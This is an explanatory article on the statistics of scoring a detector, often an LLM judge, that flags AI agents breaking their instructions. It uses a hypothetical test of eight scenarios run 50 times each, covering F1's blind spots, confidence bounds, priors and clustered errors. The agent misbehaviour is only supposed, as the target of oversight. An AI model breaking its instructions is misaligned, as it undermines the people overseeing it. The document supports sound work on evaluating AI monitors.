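# How far to trust precision, recall, F1 and zero disagreement measured on a very small test set

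## What do precision, recall, F1 and disagreement rate measure?

Precision, recall and F1 are scores for a detector, a program that decides whether each case shows some behaviour. A spam filter is a detector, and so is a program that reads the record of an AI agent's actions and decides whether the agent broke its instructions. Many detectors of agent behaviour are language models that receive a description of the behaviour and answer yes or no, and researchers often call these judges. To score a detector, a tester collects cases whose correct answers are already known and counts how often the detector gets them right. A disagreement rate is how often two answers to the same case differ, and authors use the term for at least three different pairs of answers.

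### Eight scenarios, 400 verdicts

Suppose a team has built a detector for agents that break their instructions. The team writes eight scenarios, each a distinct test situation with a known correct answer. The agent breaks its instructions in the four positive scenarios and follows them in the four negative ones. The team runs the detector 50 times on each scenario and gets one verdict per run. All 400 verdicts are correct, and the team reports precision, recall and F1 of 1.00 and a disagreement rate of zero.

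These scores come from four counts, which statisticians lay out in a table called a confusion matrix:

| | Detector raises an alarm | Detector stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour present (4 scenarios, 200 runs) | 200 true positives (TP) | 0 false negatives (FN) |
| Behaviour absent (4 scenarios, 200 runs) | 0 false positives (FP) | 200 true negatives (TN) |

A false negative is a miss and a false positive is a false alarm. The scores are ratios of the counts:

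- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are right
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real instances that the detector catches
- false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of innocent cases that set off an alarm
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It is closer to the smaller of the two than their ordinary average is. If a detector has a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.55 but F1 is only 0.18.

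In the example, precision is 200/200, recall is 200/200, the false-positive rate is 0/200 and F1 is 400/400. If we count scenarios instead of verdicts, the table holds 4, 0, 0 and 4, and every score stays the same because 4/4 equals 200/200. The ratios don't show how many cases they are based on, or that 50 runs on one scenario are not 50 independent pieces of evidence.

If the detector misses one positive scenario in 10 of its 50 runs and raises a false alarm on one negative scenario in all 50, the counts are TP = 190, FN = 10, FP = 50 and TN = 150. Precision is 190/240, or 0.79. Recall is 190/200, or 0.95. The false-positive rate is 50/200, or 0.25, and F1 is 380/440, or 0.86. The scores also don't show that all 50 false alarms come from a single scenario.

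Precision also depends on how common the behaviour is among the test cases. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an example with 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive. The classifier flags 80 of the 100 positives and 90 of the 900 negatives, so its recall is 0.80 and its false-positive rate is 0.10. Its precision is 80/170, or 0.47, so more than half of the cases it flags are negative. At the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would be 0.889 if half the cases were positive, as in the eight-scenario test, and 0.008 if one in a thousand were.

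### What F1 leaves out, and when precision does not exist

The formula for F1 leaves out true negatives, so two detectors with very different false-positive rates can have the same F1. Baygin and colleagues held true positives at 90 and false positives and false negatives at 10 each, then raised the number of true negatives from 0 to 10,000. F1 stayed at 0.900. Over the same range, the false-positive rate falls from 100%, where all ten negative cases are flagged, to about 0.1%.

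F1 ignores innocent cases that the detector correctly passes. It comes from information retrieval, the study of search, where irrelevant documents are so numerous that leaving them out is not worth counting, as *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) explains. Innocent cases do matter for a detector of misbehaviour, because each false alarm may stop an agent that was doing its job. In *Balanced Accuracy*, a position paper mostly from Meta, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) call the omission a "fatal flaw" for judges whose false alarms and misses both count. They recommend balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of innocent cases that the detector correctly passes. For the worked case with errors, that is (0.95 + 0.75) / 2, or 0.85.

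In an example from Collot and colleagues, two judges assess 1,000 labelled responses, 83 of them violations. Judge A missed 20 violations and raised 133 false alarms. Judge B missed 36 and raised 69. B scores higher on F1 and plain accuracy (the share of all verdicts that are correct), while A scores higher on balanced accuracy. Collot and colleagues treat A as the right choice, and it is right for their purpose, which is to compare how often different models misbehave. A team that has to check every alarm by hand might reasonably prefer B.

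A test with no negative scenarios can give a broken detector perfect scores. A detector that raises an alarm at everything, run only on the four positive scenarios, produces 200 true positives and no errors, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 1.00. Adding the four negative scenarios produces 200 false positives, which lowers precision to 0.50 and F1 to 0.67 and gives a false-positive rate of 100%. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from January 2026, recommends testing both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not.

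The opposite failure is a detector that never raises an alarm. Its precision is 0/0, which is undefined. Baygin and colleagues give the case of a rule that always answers "no" on 10,000 cases with 100 positives. Its accuracy is 99%, its recall is zero and its precision is undefined. F1 computed from the counts is still defined here and equals zero, but F1 computed as a harmonic mean is undefined whenever there are no true positives, a difference that *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) points out. Even the count version is undefined when a test contains no positive cases and the detector correctly raises no alarms, since TP, FP and FN are then all zero. A perfect result on the four negative scenarios alone would therefore have no F1. Software has to report something in these cases, so a printed 0 or 1 may be a programmer's convention rather than a measurement.

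### Three different disagreement rates

Run-to-run disagreement is how often two runs on the same scenario give different verdicts. Label disagreement is how often a verdict differs from the correct answer, so it is simply the error rate, (FP + FN) divided by all verdicts. Inter-detector disagreement is how often two detectors differ on the same case. Four scenarios and three detectors are enough to pull them apart. Each detector below gives the same verdict in every run:

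| Scenario | Correct answer | Detector X | Detector Y | Detector Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | no | no | no | no |

Detector X gives the same answers on every run, so its run-to-run disagreement is zero, but half of those answers are wrong, so its label disagreement is 50%. X and Y have an inter-detector disagreement of zero, yet both are wrong on scenarios 2 and 3. X and Z each have a run-to-run disagreement of zero, but they differ from each other on half the cases.

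A detector that is always correct must also give the same verdict on every run, because a yes-or-no question has only one correct answer. In the eight-scenario test, all 400 verdicts were correct, so run-to-run disagreement had to be zero. Reporting zero disagreement alongside a perfect F1 therefore adds no information. Zero disagreement does not imply that the verdicts are correct, as Detector X shows.

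A real detector behaves somewhat like X. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and other harms. The same 2,332 cases went through the service three times, and the decision differed between runs for only 74 of them (3.2%). Recall on the English app-fraud cases was 84.9%, 84.0% and 84.9%, so the service missed about 15% of that fraud in each run. Because so few decisions changed, it probably missed mostly the same cases each time.

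Run-to-run disagreement can be measured in several ways. *SITO* counts the cases that changed at least once. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, uses a "flip rate", the share of runs that depart from the majority verdict. A third measure is how often two runs picked at random differ. If a detector raises an alarm in 45 of 50 runs on one scenario, the flip rate is 5/50, or 10%, but two random runs differ 18% of the time, since 225 of the 1,225 possible pairs are mixed. *SITO* would count the scenario as one changed case. All three measures are zero when every verdict is the same, so the choice between them doesn't affect the running example, but it matters when comparing published rates that are above zero.

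Yagubyan also measured disagreement between judges. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, chose the better of two stored answers to 29 questions, 50 times per question. The average flip rate was 13.6%, and the two models agreed 76% of the time. The answers were deliberately close in quality, which makes this a stress test. Their order also varied at random between repeats, so some of the flips may come from a preference for whichever answer came first.

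More recent models show the same separation. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 compared research ideas. When the order of the ideas was reversed, GPT-5.6 Sol kept its choice at least 89.0% of the time on three of the criteria, and Claude Opus 4.8 at least 80.3%. The two models matched each other exactly in 82.0% of comparisons, but matched human preferences in only 63.7% and 65.0%. Their mismatch with humans is a weak stand-in for label disagreement, because the human annotators matched one another in only 44.0% of cases, and many of the mismatches were ties rather than opposite choices. Still, a reader who saw only "agreement: 82%" could not tell which comparison it described.

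### What a holdout set is for

People who build a detector reword its prompt, add examples, or move the threshold (the score above which it raises an alarm), and they keep the changes that work on the scenarios they are using. Some of those changes help in general, and others help only on those scenarios. A holdout set is a group of scenarios that the builders use only to test the finished detector.

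Baygin and colleagues chose thresholds by several rules on 2,000 cases and applied them unchanged to another 2,000, weighting a miss 20 times as heavily as a false alarm. The threshold with the lowest weighted error on the first set did slightly worse on the second than one chosen to catch at least 95% of positives (279.5 against 274.0 per 1,000 cases). The difference is small, as expected when tuning a single number on 2,000 cases. Someone rewriting a whole prompt around a handful of scenarios can overfit to them far more.

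For a detector built on a language model, the prompt is the main thing to freeze. *Impact Is Not Invalidation* (2026), a study of tools that check claims about software code, fixed all prompts before evaluating the 244 held-out claims. The running example assumes that the team did the same and that the eight scenarios are a true holdout set.

### Running the detector again, or running the agent again

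"Fifty runs per scenario" can describe two different experiments. The team can save one full transcript of the agent's messages and actions for each scenario and run the detector on it 50 times, or it can have the agent attempt each scenario 50 times and run the detector once on each transcript. With eight scenarios, both designs produce 400 verdicts, but the first uses eight transcripts and the second uses 400.

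With stored transcripts, any variation in the verdicts comes from the detector. If the detector is a fixed rule written in code, all 50 runs give the same verdicts. A language model picks its words partly at random, so its verdict can change. Yagubyan found that switching off the randomness reduced the inconsistency but didn't remove it. Inspect, the testing framework of the UK's AI Security Institute, makes repeated scoring easy because it can score a saved log without generating any new output. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* also includes a short program that passes one log to four different grader models. Comparing those models' verdicts measures inter-detector disagreement.

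Fresh transcripts take more work to produce and vary more. The case study in *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* ran nine models on 71 cybersecurity tasks with ten attempts at each, which produced 6,390 transcripts, many over 10,000 words long. A detector that reads fresh transcripts has to cope with different wording and different sequences of actions, so 50 correct verdicts out of 50 are stronger evidence than they would be on a stored one. But an agent that broke its instructions on one attempt may follow them on the next, so the correct answer can differ between transcripts of the same scenario. Somebody has to check each transcript, or the test will count a correct "no" as a miss. Whether the transcripts are fresh or stored, the test covers only eight situations.

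### The eight scenarios, or the ninth

A test result can be used to answer how the detector performs on exactly the scenarios tested (the fixed-set question) or how it performs on scenarios it has not been tested on (the new-scenario question). *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes this distinction for tests of AI systems in general. It calls performance on the questions in a test "benchmark accuracy" and performance across the wider set of similar questions "generalized accuracy". The two can differ and require different calculations, but NIST says evaluators often report a single figure without saying which one it estimates.

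Both questions are legitimate. A team that has just edited its detector's prompt may only want to know whether the detector still handles the eight scenarios it handled last week. Rerunning those eight answers this fixed-set question. A team about to use the detector on live agents is asking about new scenarios, because those agents will get into situations that the test set doesn't cover.

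## What does a perfect score on eight scenarios prove?

Let p be the detector's error rate on scenarios it has not been tested on. To infer anything about p from eight correct answers, we have to assume something about where the eight scenarios came from. The simplest assumption is that they are independent random draws from the situations live agents will get into, so that each had the same chance p of producing a wrong verdict.

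This assumption is unlikely to be quite true. The team wrote its scenarios by hand, probably with particular failures in mind, and scenarios chosen that way can easily be simpler or more alike than those in live use. The assumption is still the right place to start, because we can then calculate how little eight scenarios could prove even if the team had sampled them perfectly.

Below, each scenario counts once, as a pass, because all 50 of its verdicts were correct. The error rate p includes both misses and false alarms. Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated from only four scenarios, so their uncertainty is larger than the figures given below for p.

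### How often a flawed detector gets a clean record

A detector with error rate p gets a randomly drawn scenario right with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, these probabilities multiply, so the chance of getting all n scenarios right is (1 − p)^n. A detector with a 10% error rate therefore has a 0.9^8, or 43%, chance of a perfect score on eight scenarios.

| True error rate | Chance of 8 correct out of 8 |
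|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 30% | 6% |
| 40% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 0.4% |

A detector that fails on one new scenario in ten still has about a 40% chance of getting perfect precision, recall and F1 on eight test scenarios.

A perfect score on eight scenarios does little to distinguish a good detector from a mediocre one, which is what most teams want to do. A detector with a 1% error rate is only about twice as likely to get a perfect score as one with a 10% error rate (92% against 43%), yet over 1,000 new scenarios the first would make about 10 mistakes and the second about 100. The test is much better at separating a good detector from a terrible one, since a perfect score is 16 times as likely at a 1% error rate as at 30%.

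### The largest error rate that fits the result

The same formula also works backwards. Instead of picking an error rate and computing the chance of a clean record, we can pick a chance and solve for the error rate. The usual choice is 5%:

- (1 − p)^8 = 0.05
- 1 − p = 0.05^(1/8) = 0.688
- p = 0.312

The 95% upper bound on the error rate after eight scenarios without an error is therefore 31%. A detector that gets 31% of new scenarios wrong would still score eight out of eight about once in 20 tests. *A modified rule of three for the one-sided binomial confidence interval*, by Turpin, Patin and colleagues, gives the equivalent lower limit on the success rate as 0.05^(1/n), which is 69% for eight scenarios.

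The 5% is a convention. For a chosen chance α, the bound is 1 − α^(1/n), which for eight scenarios gives 25% when α is 10% and 44% when α is 1%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* notes that the freedom to choose α can matter when researchers interpret small early trials. Statistical software may also print 37% for the same data because it uses a two-sided interval, which reserves 2.5% for each end even though the lower limit is already 0 when there are no errors. Both the one-sided and two-sided bounds come from the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses exact probabilities instead of a bell-curve approximation. *How many to sample?*, a guide to monitoring animal welfare, notes that exact methods are more accurate when samples are small or the event is rare.

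The 31% is an upper bound on the error rate, which could well be 2%. The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If many teams drew their scenarios at random and computed the bound the same way, whatever number of errors they found, at least 95% of them would get a bound at or above their detector's true error rate. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this detector's error rate is below 31%. Calculating that probability would require a starting view of which error rates were plausible, and the bound uses none.

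Some statisticians dislike relying on tests that nobody ran. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* (Browne and Eddings, 2002), a pair of letters to a statistics journal, Eddings proposed judging each error rate by how likely it makes the actual result, compared with the rate that makes it most likely. Here that rate is zero, which makes eight correct answers certain. An error rate of 23% makes them 8 times less likely, and one of 35% makes them 32 times less likely. Eddings gives 8 and 32 as typical cut-offs. The 95% bound of 31% corresponds to a factor of 20, so the two approaches give similar limits.

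### The rule of three

You can estimate the bound without a calculator. Taking natural logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p is close to 3 and the bound is close to 3/n.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, made the rule well known in medicine. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, credit them with proposing it, but it seems to be older. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, calls its origin unknown and dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

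Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, retell the 1983 paper's main example. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent, a substance that makes scans easier to read, that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has the reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/167, or 1.8%, which is 12 times the old agent's known risk. But if the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance that none of the 167 patients would react. The same problem arises when a team wants to replace a detector whose known error rate is 5% with a new one that has made no errors in testing. A new detector with the same 5% error rate would pass all eight scenarios 66% of the time.

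The rule of three is meant for samples larger than eight. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who claimed zero deaths or complications, but only for more than 30 patients. Quigley and colleagues also require at least 30 observations. For eight scenarios the rule gives 3/8, or 37.5%, while the exact bound is 31.2%. The rule overestimates the bound because it replaces ln(1 − p) with −p, and at p = 0.312 the logarithm is −0.374. With three scenarios the rule gives 100%, and with two it gives an impossible 150%.

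Browne calculated that 3/n is too high by 20% or more for samples under nine, by 7.8% at 20 and by just over 2% at 80. He suggested 3/(n + 1.7), which gives 30.9% for eight scenarios. His letter misprinted the exact bound as 1 − 0.95^(1/n), and the reply to it corrected 0.95 to 0.05. For eight scenarios, the misprinted formula gives an upper bound of 0.6%.

### How many clean scenarios a stronger claim needs

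Solving the same equation for n gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up, which is the number of scenarios a detector must pass without error to lower the bound to a chosen level p.

| Upper bound on the error rate | Clean scenarios needed, 95% | Clean scenarios needed, 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Supporting an upper bound on the error rate that is ten times lower takes about ten times as many scenarios. If the detector makes one error, the team needs 46 scenarios instead of 29 to support a bound of 10%. A detector can also fail this kind of test when the claim about it is true. If its real error rate is 5%, which is within the 10% bound, it has only a 23% chance of completing 29 scenarios without a mistake.

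Safety engineers have published similar tables for ordinary software. An annex to IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, lists how many failure-free uses a program needs to qualify for a given reliability claim. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the annex is guidance, not a requirement.

### The chance of failing the next scenario

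The upper bound is not the probability that the detector will get the next scenario wrong, which many people would ask for first. A Bayesian analysis can calculate that probability, but it needs a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the team believed about p before the test.

A common neutral choice is the uniform prior, which treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior at each value of p by the chance of the observed result at that value, here (1 − p)^8, and rescales so that the total probability is 1. This gives the posterior, a Beta(1, 9) distribution with density 9(1 − p)^8. In a Beta(a, b) distribution, a and b act like counts of errors and successes, and the average is a/(a + b). The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), and eight successes raise b from 1 to 9.

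The probability that the detector fails on the next scenario is the mean of Beta(1, 9), which is 1/10. After n scenarios without a failure, this probability is 1/(n + 2), a result Laplace derived in the eighteenth century.

On these assumptions, a team with a perfect score has about a 53% chance of getting another one on eight new scenarios. For a known p, the chance is (1 − p)^8. Averaging that over the posterior means integrating 9(1 − p)^16 from 0 to 1, which gives 9/17.

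The posterior also gives a 37% chance that the error rate p is below 5% and a 9% chance that it is below 1%. Its 95th percentile is 28%, slightly under the 31% bound.

### The dispute over priors

Winkler and colleagues object to using a default prior like this when the count is zero. Default priors are popular because they hardly affect the answer when there is plenty of data, but with a count of zero they affect it a great deal. Two others are in common use besides the uniform prior: the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100%, and Beta(0, 0), which puts all the weight at those two extremes. For ten trials with a count of zero, Winkler and colleagues found that the 95% point ranges from nearly zero to 23.8%, depending on which default the analyst picks.

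The table applies these priors to the eight scenarios. The last two rows use priors that someone might have a reason to hold. The optimist's prior is equivalent to having seen 20 earlier scenarios with one error, and the sceptic's to having seen 20 with four errors.

| Prior | Expected error rate before the test | Chance of failing the next scenario, after the test |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 10% |
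| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 5.6% |
| Beta(0, 0) | undefined | 0% |
| Optimist, Beta(1, 19) | 5% | 3.6% |
| Sceptic, Beta(4, 16) | 20% | 14% |

Winkler and colleagues also argue that the defaults describe beliefs that nobody holds. All three are symmetric, so they give half their probability to rates above 50%. A team that used one for its own detector would be assuming an even chance that the detector is wrong more than half the time. The researchers recommend asking people what they expect. In the contrast-agent example, they start from an expected risk of 0.15%, the old agent's rate, and 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, they can be 95% confident that the risk is below 0.11%, compared with 1.8% under the rule of three.

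They responded to Browne's shortcut for small samples by arguing that a small sample creates "an obligation" to think hard about the prior, because the data alone can't establish much. Eddings agreed that decisions need realistic priors, but he called it "dubious" to represent ignorance by a probability distribution at all.

They are right that the uniform prior is a strange description of what a team believes. But their advice works best when there is a record to draw on, as with the old contrast agent. A team that has just built a detector may have only its own optimism to go on. Eight clean scenarios cut an optimist's expected error rate from 5% to 3.6% and a sceptic's from 20% to 14%, so their estimates still differ by a factor of four. Both estimates still depend mostly on the prior, so a reader who doesn't share the team's prior has little reason to accept its conclusion.

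Winkler and colleagues also point out that, whichever prior one prefers, a cautious bound can lead to a risky decision. Co-author Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, tested positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects one baby in 250,000. If the false-positive rate were really zero, Casey would certainly have had the disorder. If it were 3/13,000, the upper bound given by the rule of three, the probability would be only 1.8%. Winkler and colleagues' own estimate, which combined the record with expert opinion about the test, was 5.3%, almost three times as high. The "conservative" bound would therefore have made a sick baby look less likely to be sick. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) shows that a change from 0 to 1 false positive in 13,000 lowers the probability from 100% to 4.9%.

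A team with no false alarms on its four negative scenarios will believe every alarm in live use if it enters zero as the false-positive rate. If it enters the upper bound and the behaviour is rare, it will dismiss nearly all of them. The team needs a best estimate instead for a calculation like this. Quigley and colleagues propose 2/(5n) after n trials with no events, which approximates the estimate with the smallest worst-case expected error. This gives an overall error rate of 5% after eight scenarios with no errors, close to the Jeffreys figure.

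### What testing without failures can show

Engineers who certify software for aircraft and nuclear plants have argued for decades about how much a record without failures proves. The standard reference is *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). It asks how much evidence a long test without failures provides that software meets a requirement such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight.

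They assumed that failures arrive at random at a constant unknown rate, and gave every rate equal weight beforehand. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of lasting another t hours is then t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so a clean period of any length gives an even chance of another just as long. The 9/17 for eight scenarios comes from the same reasoning applied to separate trials, and it gets closer to one half as the number of scenarios grows. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, engineers would first have to watch the software run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

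Littlewood and Strigini then checked whether a confident prior could justify the claim. Suppose the software has run for 1,000 hours without failing and the engineer wants even odds that it will last a million more. In one of their worked cases, the engineer had to start out believing there was a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours. The 1,000 hours of testing raised that to 50%, so nearly all of the final confidence came from the prior.

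A confident prior therefore needs its own evidence, and the obvious source is the builder's track record. Littlewood and Strigini also apply Laplace's formula here. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, its probability of succeeding next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A team whose last eight detectors all turned out well could be 90% confident that the ninth will too. Even that figure assumes the new detector is similar enough to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini say that no convincing measure of similarity exists for software.

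Detectors of agent behaviour rarely have to meet a one-in-a-billion standard, and the 1993 argument doesn't set a fixed limit on what testing can prove. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained that people kept citing them for limits they had never stated, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. What a test can support depends on the system, how much testing is feasible and how much confidence the decision requires. They added that faster computers had made very long tests practical, which shifts the doubt to the test equipment and to whatever decides which answers are correct. The same would happen if a detector test grew from eight scenarios to 2,995. The team would then be claiming an error rate below one in a thousand, and a handful of wrongly labelled scenarios could matter more than sampling error.

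### What eight clean scenarios rule out

A detector that decided by flipping a coin would get all eight scenarios right once in 256 tries, or 0.4% of the time. Guessing "yes" more or less often would only lower that chance, because a detector that raises an alarm at random with probability q gets a perfect score with probability q^4 × (1 − q)^4, which is highest when q is one half. A detector that always raises an alarm, or never does, gets four of the eight right. The perfect score is therefore good evidence that the verdicts depend on something that differs between the four positive and four negative scenarios, which could be the misbehaviour itself or a giveaway in how the team wrote them.

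The result also makes major faults unlikely. A program that swaps "yes" and "no", or that drops the end of a long transcript, where the violation usually happens, would almost certainly have failed at least one of the four positive scenarios. The result also shows that the version the team tested classified these eight scenarios correctly.

A perfect score on eight scenarios may be all a team needs to choose among early prototypes. The team can reasonably drop the ones that fail and run a larger test on the one that passed. Letting that prototype stop live agents without human review is harder to defend, because a prototype with an error rate of one in ten would get the same perfect score 43% of the time.

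## Do repeated runs of the same eight scenarios add evidence?

The 31% bound rightly counts each scenario once, although the team ran the detector 50 times on each. Counting all 400 verdicts in the same formula would give 1 − 0.05^(1/400), or 0.75%, which is about 42 times lower. Publishing that figure would mean claiming that the detector makes at most about one mistake in 134 cases.

The formula multiplies the chances of a correct answer on each run, which is valid only if the runs are independent. Repeated runs of one scenario are not independent, because a correct answer on one makes a correct answer on the next more likely. Suppose a detector always misses violations that happen through a second program the agent has started, that these cases make up 10% of live situations, and that it judges everything else correctly. Eight randomly drawn scenarios have a 0.9^8, or 43%, chance of including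 none of these cases. If that happens, all 400 verdicts are correct, and the team reports an upper bound of 0.75% for a detector with a real error rate of 10%. The bound is therefore wrong 43% of the time in this example, although the method should fail at most 5% of the time.

If the detector instead had an independent 10% chance of error on every run, the probability of 400 correct verdicts would be about 5 in 10 billion billion. The 0.75% bound would then hold for new scenarios too. So the value of the extra runs depends on whether errors vary from run to run or recur on particular scenarios.

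### Where the 0.75% bound is valid

The 0.75% is a correct answer to the fixed-set question. Let p₁ to p₈ be the detector's error rates on the eight scenarios, where each is the share of runs it would get wrong if the team kept running that scenario forever. The eight rates can differ. If the runs are independent, the chance of 400 correct verdicts is

(1 − p₁)^50 × (1 − p₂)^50 × … × (1 − p₈)^50

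For any given average error rate, this product is largest when all eight rates are equal, because a geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary average. The chance of a clean record is therefore at most (1 − average error rate)^400, which falls below 5% once the average error rate passes 0.75%.

*Confidence intervals for average success probabilities* (Mattner and Tasto, 2014) proves more generally that, at 95% confidence, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson upper bound also holds for an average of unequal error rates, unless every trial but one is an error. It also notes that several earlier papers wrongly claimed there were no exceptions. *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability* (Bancal and Sekatski, 2022) gives a compact formula for the tightest limits of this kind, which agrees with the 0.75% when there are no errors.

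Both proofs assume independent trials. If the model's provider stores responses and reuses them for identical prompts, 50 runs of a scenario produce 50 copies of one verdict, and the 0.75% figure does not hold even for the eight scenarios.

An average error rate of 0.75% is also compatible with a much higher rate on one scenario. A detector that erred in 5.8% of runs on one scenario and never on the other seven would have an average error rate of 0.73%, and it would still get all 400 verdicts right about one time in 20.

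Sometimes performance on a fixed list is all that matters. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving-theory test with published questions, where the goal is to know those questions. Similarly, a team rechecking its eight scenarios after an update can use the 0.75% figure for those scenarios, but not for live agents.

### Why more runs stop helping

We can split the uncertainty in a score into two parts to see how much repeated runs can help with new scenarios. Suppose the team draws N scenarios at random, runs the detector R times on each, and calculates the share of wrong verdicts.

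- Scenario i has its own error rate, p_i. One verdict on it is either wrong or right, so its variance is p_i(1 − p_i).
- Averaging R independent runs divides that variance by R. The average of p_i(1 − p_i) over all possible scenarios is the within-scenario variance, W.
- The error rates themselves differ from scenario to scenario. The variance of p_i is the between-scenario variance, B.
- By the law of total variance, the two parts add. The average result on one randomly drawn scenario has variance B + W/R.
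- Averaging over N independently drawn scenarios divides everything by N.

The variance of the score is therefore

(B + W/R) / N

More runs shrink only W/R. With unlimited runs the variance is still B/N, and only more scenarios can reduce it.

The table below applies this to a detector with an average error rate of 10%, B = 0.067 and W = 0.023. The standard error is the square root of the variance, roughly the typical distance between the measured error rate and the true one.

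| Scenarios | Runs on each | Total verdicts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 10.6 points |
| 8 | 50 | 400 | 9.2 points |
| 8 | unlimited | unlimited | 9.1 points |
| 16 | 1 | 16 | 7.5 points |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 1.5 points |

Sixteen scenarios run once each give a more precise estimate than eight scenarios run any number of times.

Social scientists have long handled grouped data this way. *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, by Miller (2024) of Anthropic, applies their methods to language model tests. It treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions. When questions come in groups, the groups are the independent draws, so the analyst should calculate a clustered standard error, which accounts for the similarity of results within a group.

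The correction can be large. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. For an Anthropic model, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 when clustering them by passage. At that ratio, the 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, RACE-H, clustering raised the standard error by only 10%, so grouped questions don't always provide much overlapping information.

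Repeated runs of one question are also a group, and Miller warns against calculating a standard error from all the pooled answers. He gives an example in which question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to certain, which makes W twice B. In that case, running each question twice removes a third of the variance, running it six times removes five ninths, and no number of runs can remove more than two thirds.

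### How many observations 400 verdicts are worth

The balance between the two variances has a standard measure, the intraclass correlation:

ρ = B / (B + W)

ρ is also the correlation between the results of two runs on the same scenario. If ρ is 0, every scenario has the same error rate and errors fall at random across runs. If ρ is 1, every scenario is either always right or always wrong.

Substituting ρ into the variance of the score gives

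(B + W)/(NR) × [1 + (R − 1)ρ]

Here (B + W)/(NR) is the variance that NR independent verdicts would have. The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. Dividing the number of verdicts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent verdicts that would give the same precision.

A study of language models on programming problems, discussed below, found a median ρ of 0.744. With 50 runs on each of eight scenarios:

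- design effect = 1 + 49 × 0.744 = 37.5
- effective sample size = 400 / 37.5 = 10.7

The 400 verdicts are worth about 11 independent ones. Five runs per scenario would already have given 10.1, and unlimited runs would give 8/0.744, or 10.8. Other values of ρ lead to very different answers:

| Intraclass correlation | Design effect at 50 runs | Effective sample size out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 400 |
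| 0.1 | 5.9 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | 16 |
| 0.744 | 37.5 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 47.6 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 50 | 8 |

Using a fresh transcript for every run will probably lower ρ and raise the effective sample size.

The team can't calculate ρ from its own result. All 400 verdicts were correct, so the estimates of B and W are both zero and ρ is 0/0. The team would have to take a value from elsewhere, and one from programming problems may not suit a detector of agent misbehaviour.

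An effective sample size also describes the precision of an average, so we can't put 10.7 into the formula for a record with no errors. A single wrong verdict in a scenario's 50 runs breaks a clean record, so a clean record is less likely than it would be with 10.7 independent verdicts. Suppose error rates vary between scenarios according to a beta distribution with a mean of 10% and ρ = 0.744. The chance of 400 correct verdicts is then about 14%, compared with 43% for one run of each of the eight scenarios. Under the same assumptions, the 95% upper bound on the average error rate would be about 15% instead of 31%.

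Repeats can therefore add evidence about new scenarios when some errors are intermittent. If every error is persistent, they add none, and the bound goes back to 31%. You can't tell from a clean record which is the case, but the 31% bound holds either way, because a scenario is never more likely to pass all 50 runs than to pass one.

### Sixteen models on 99 programming problems

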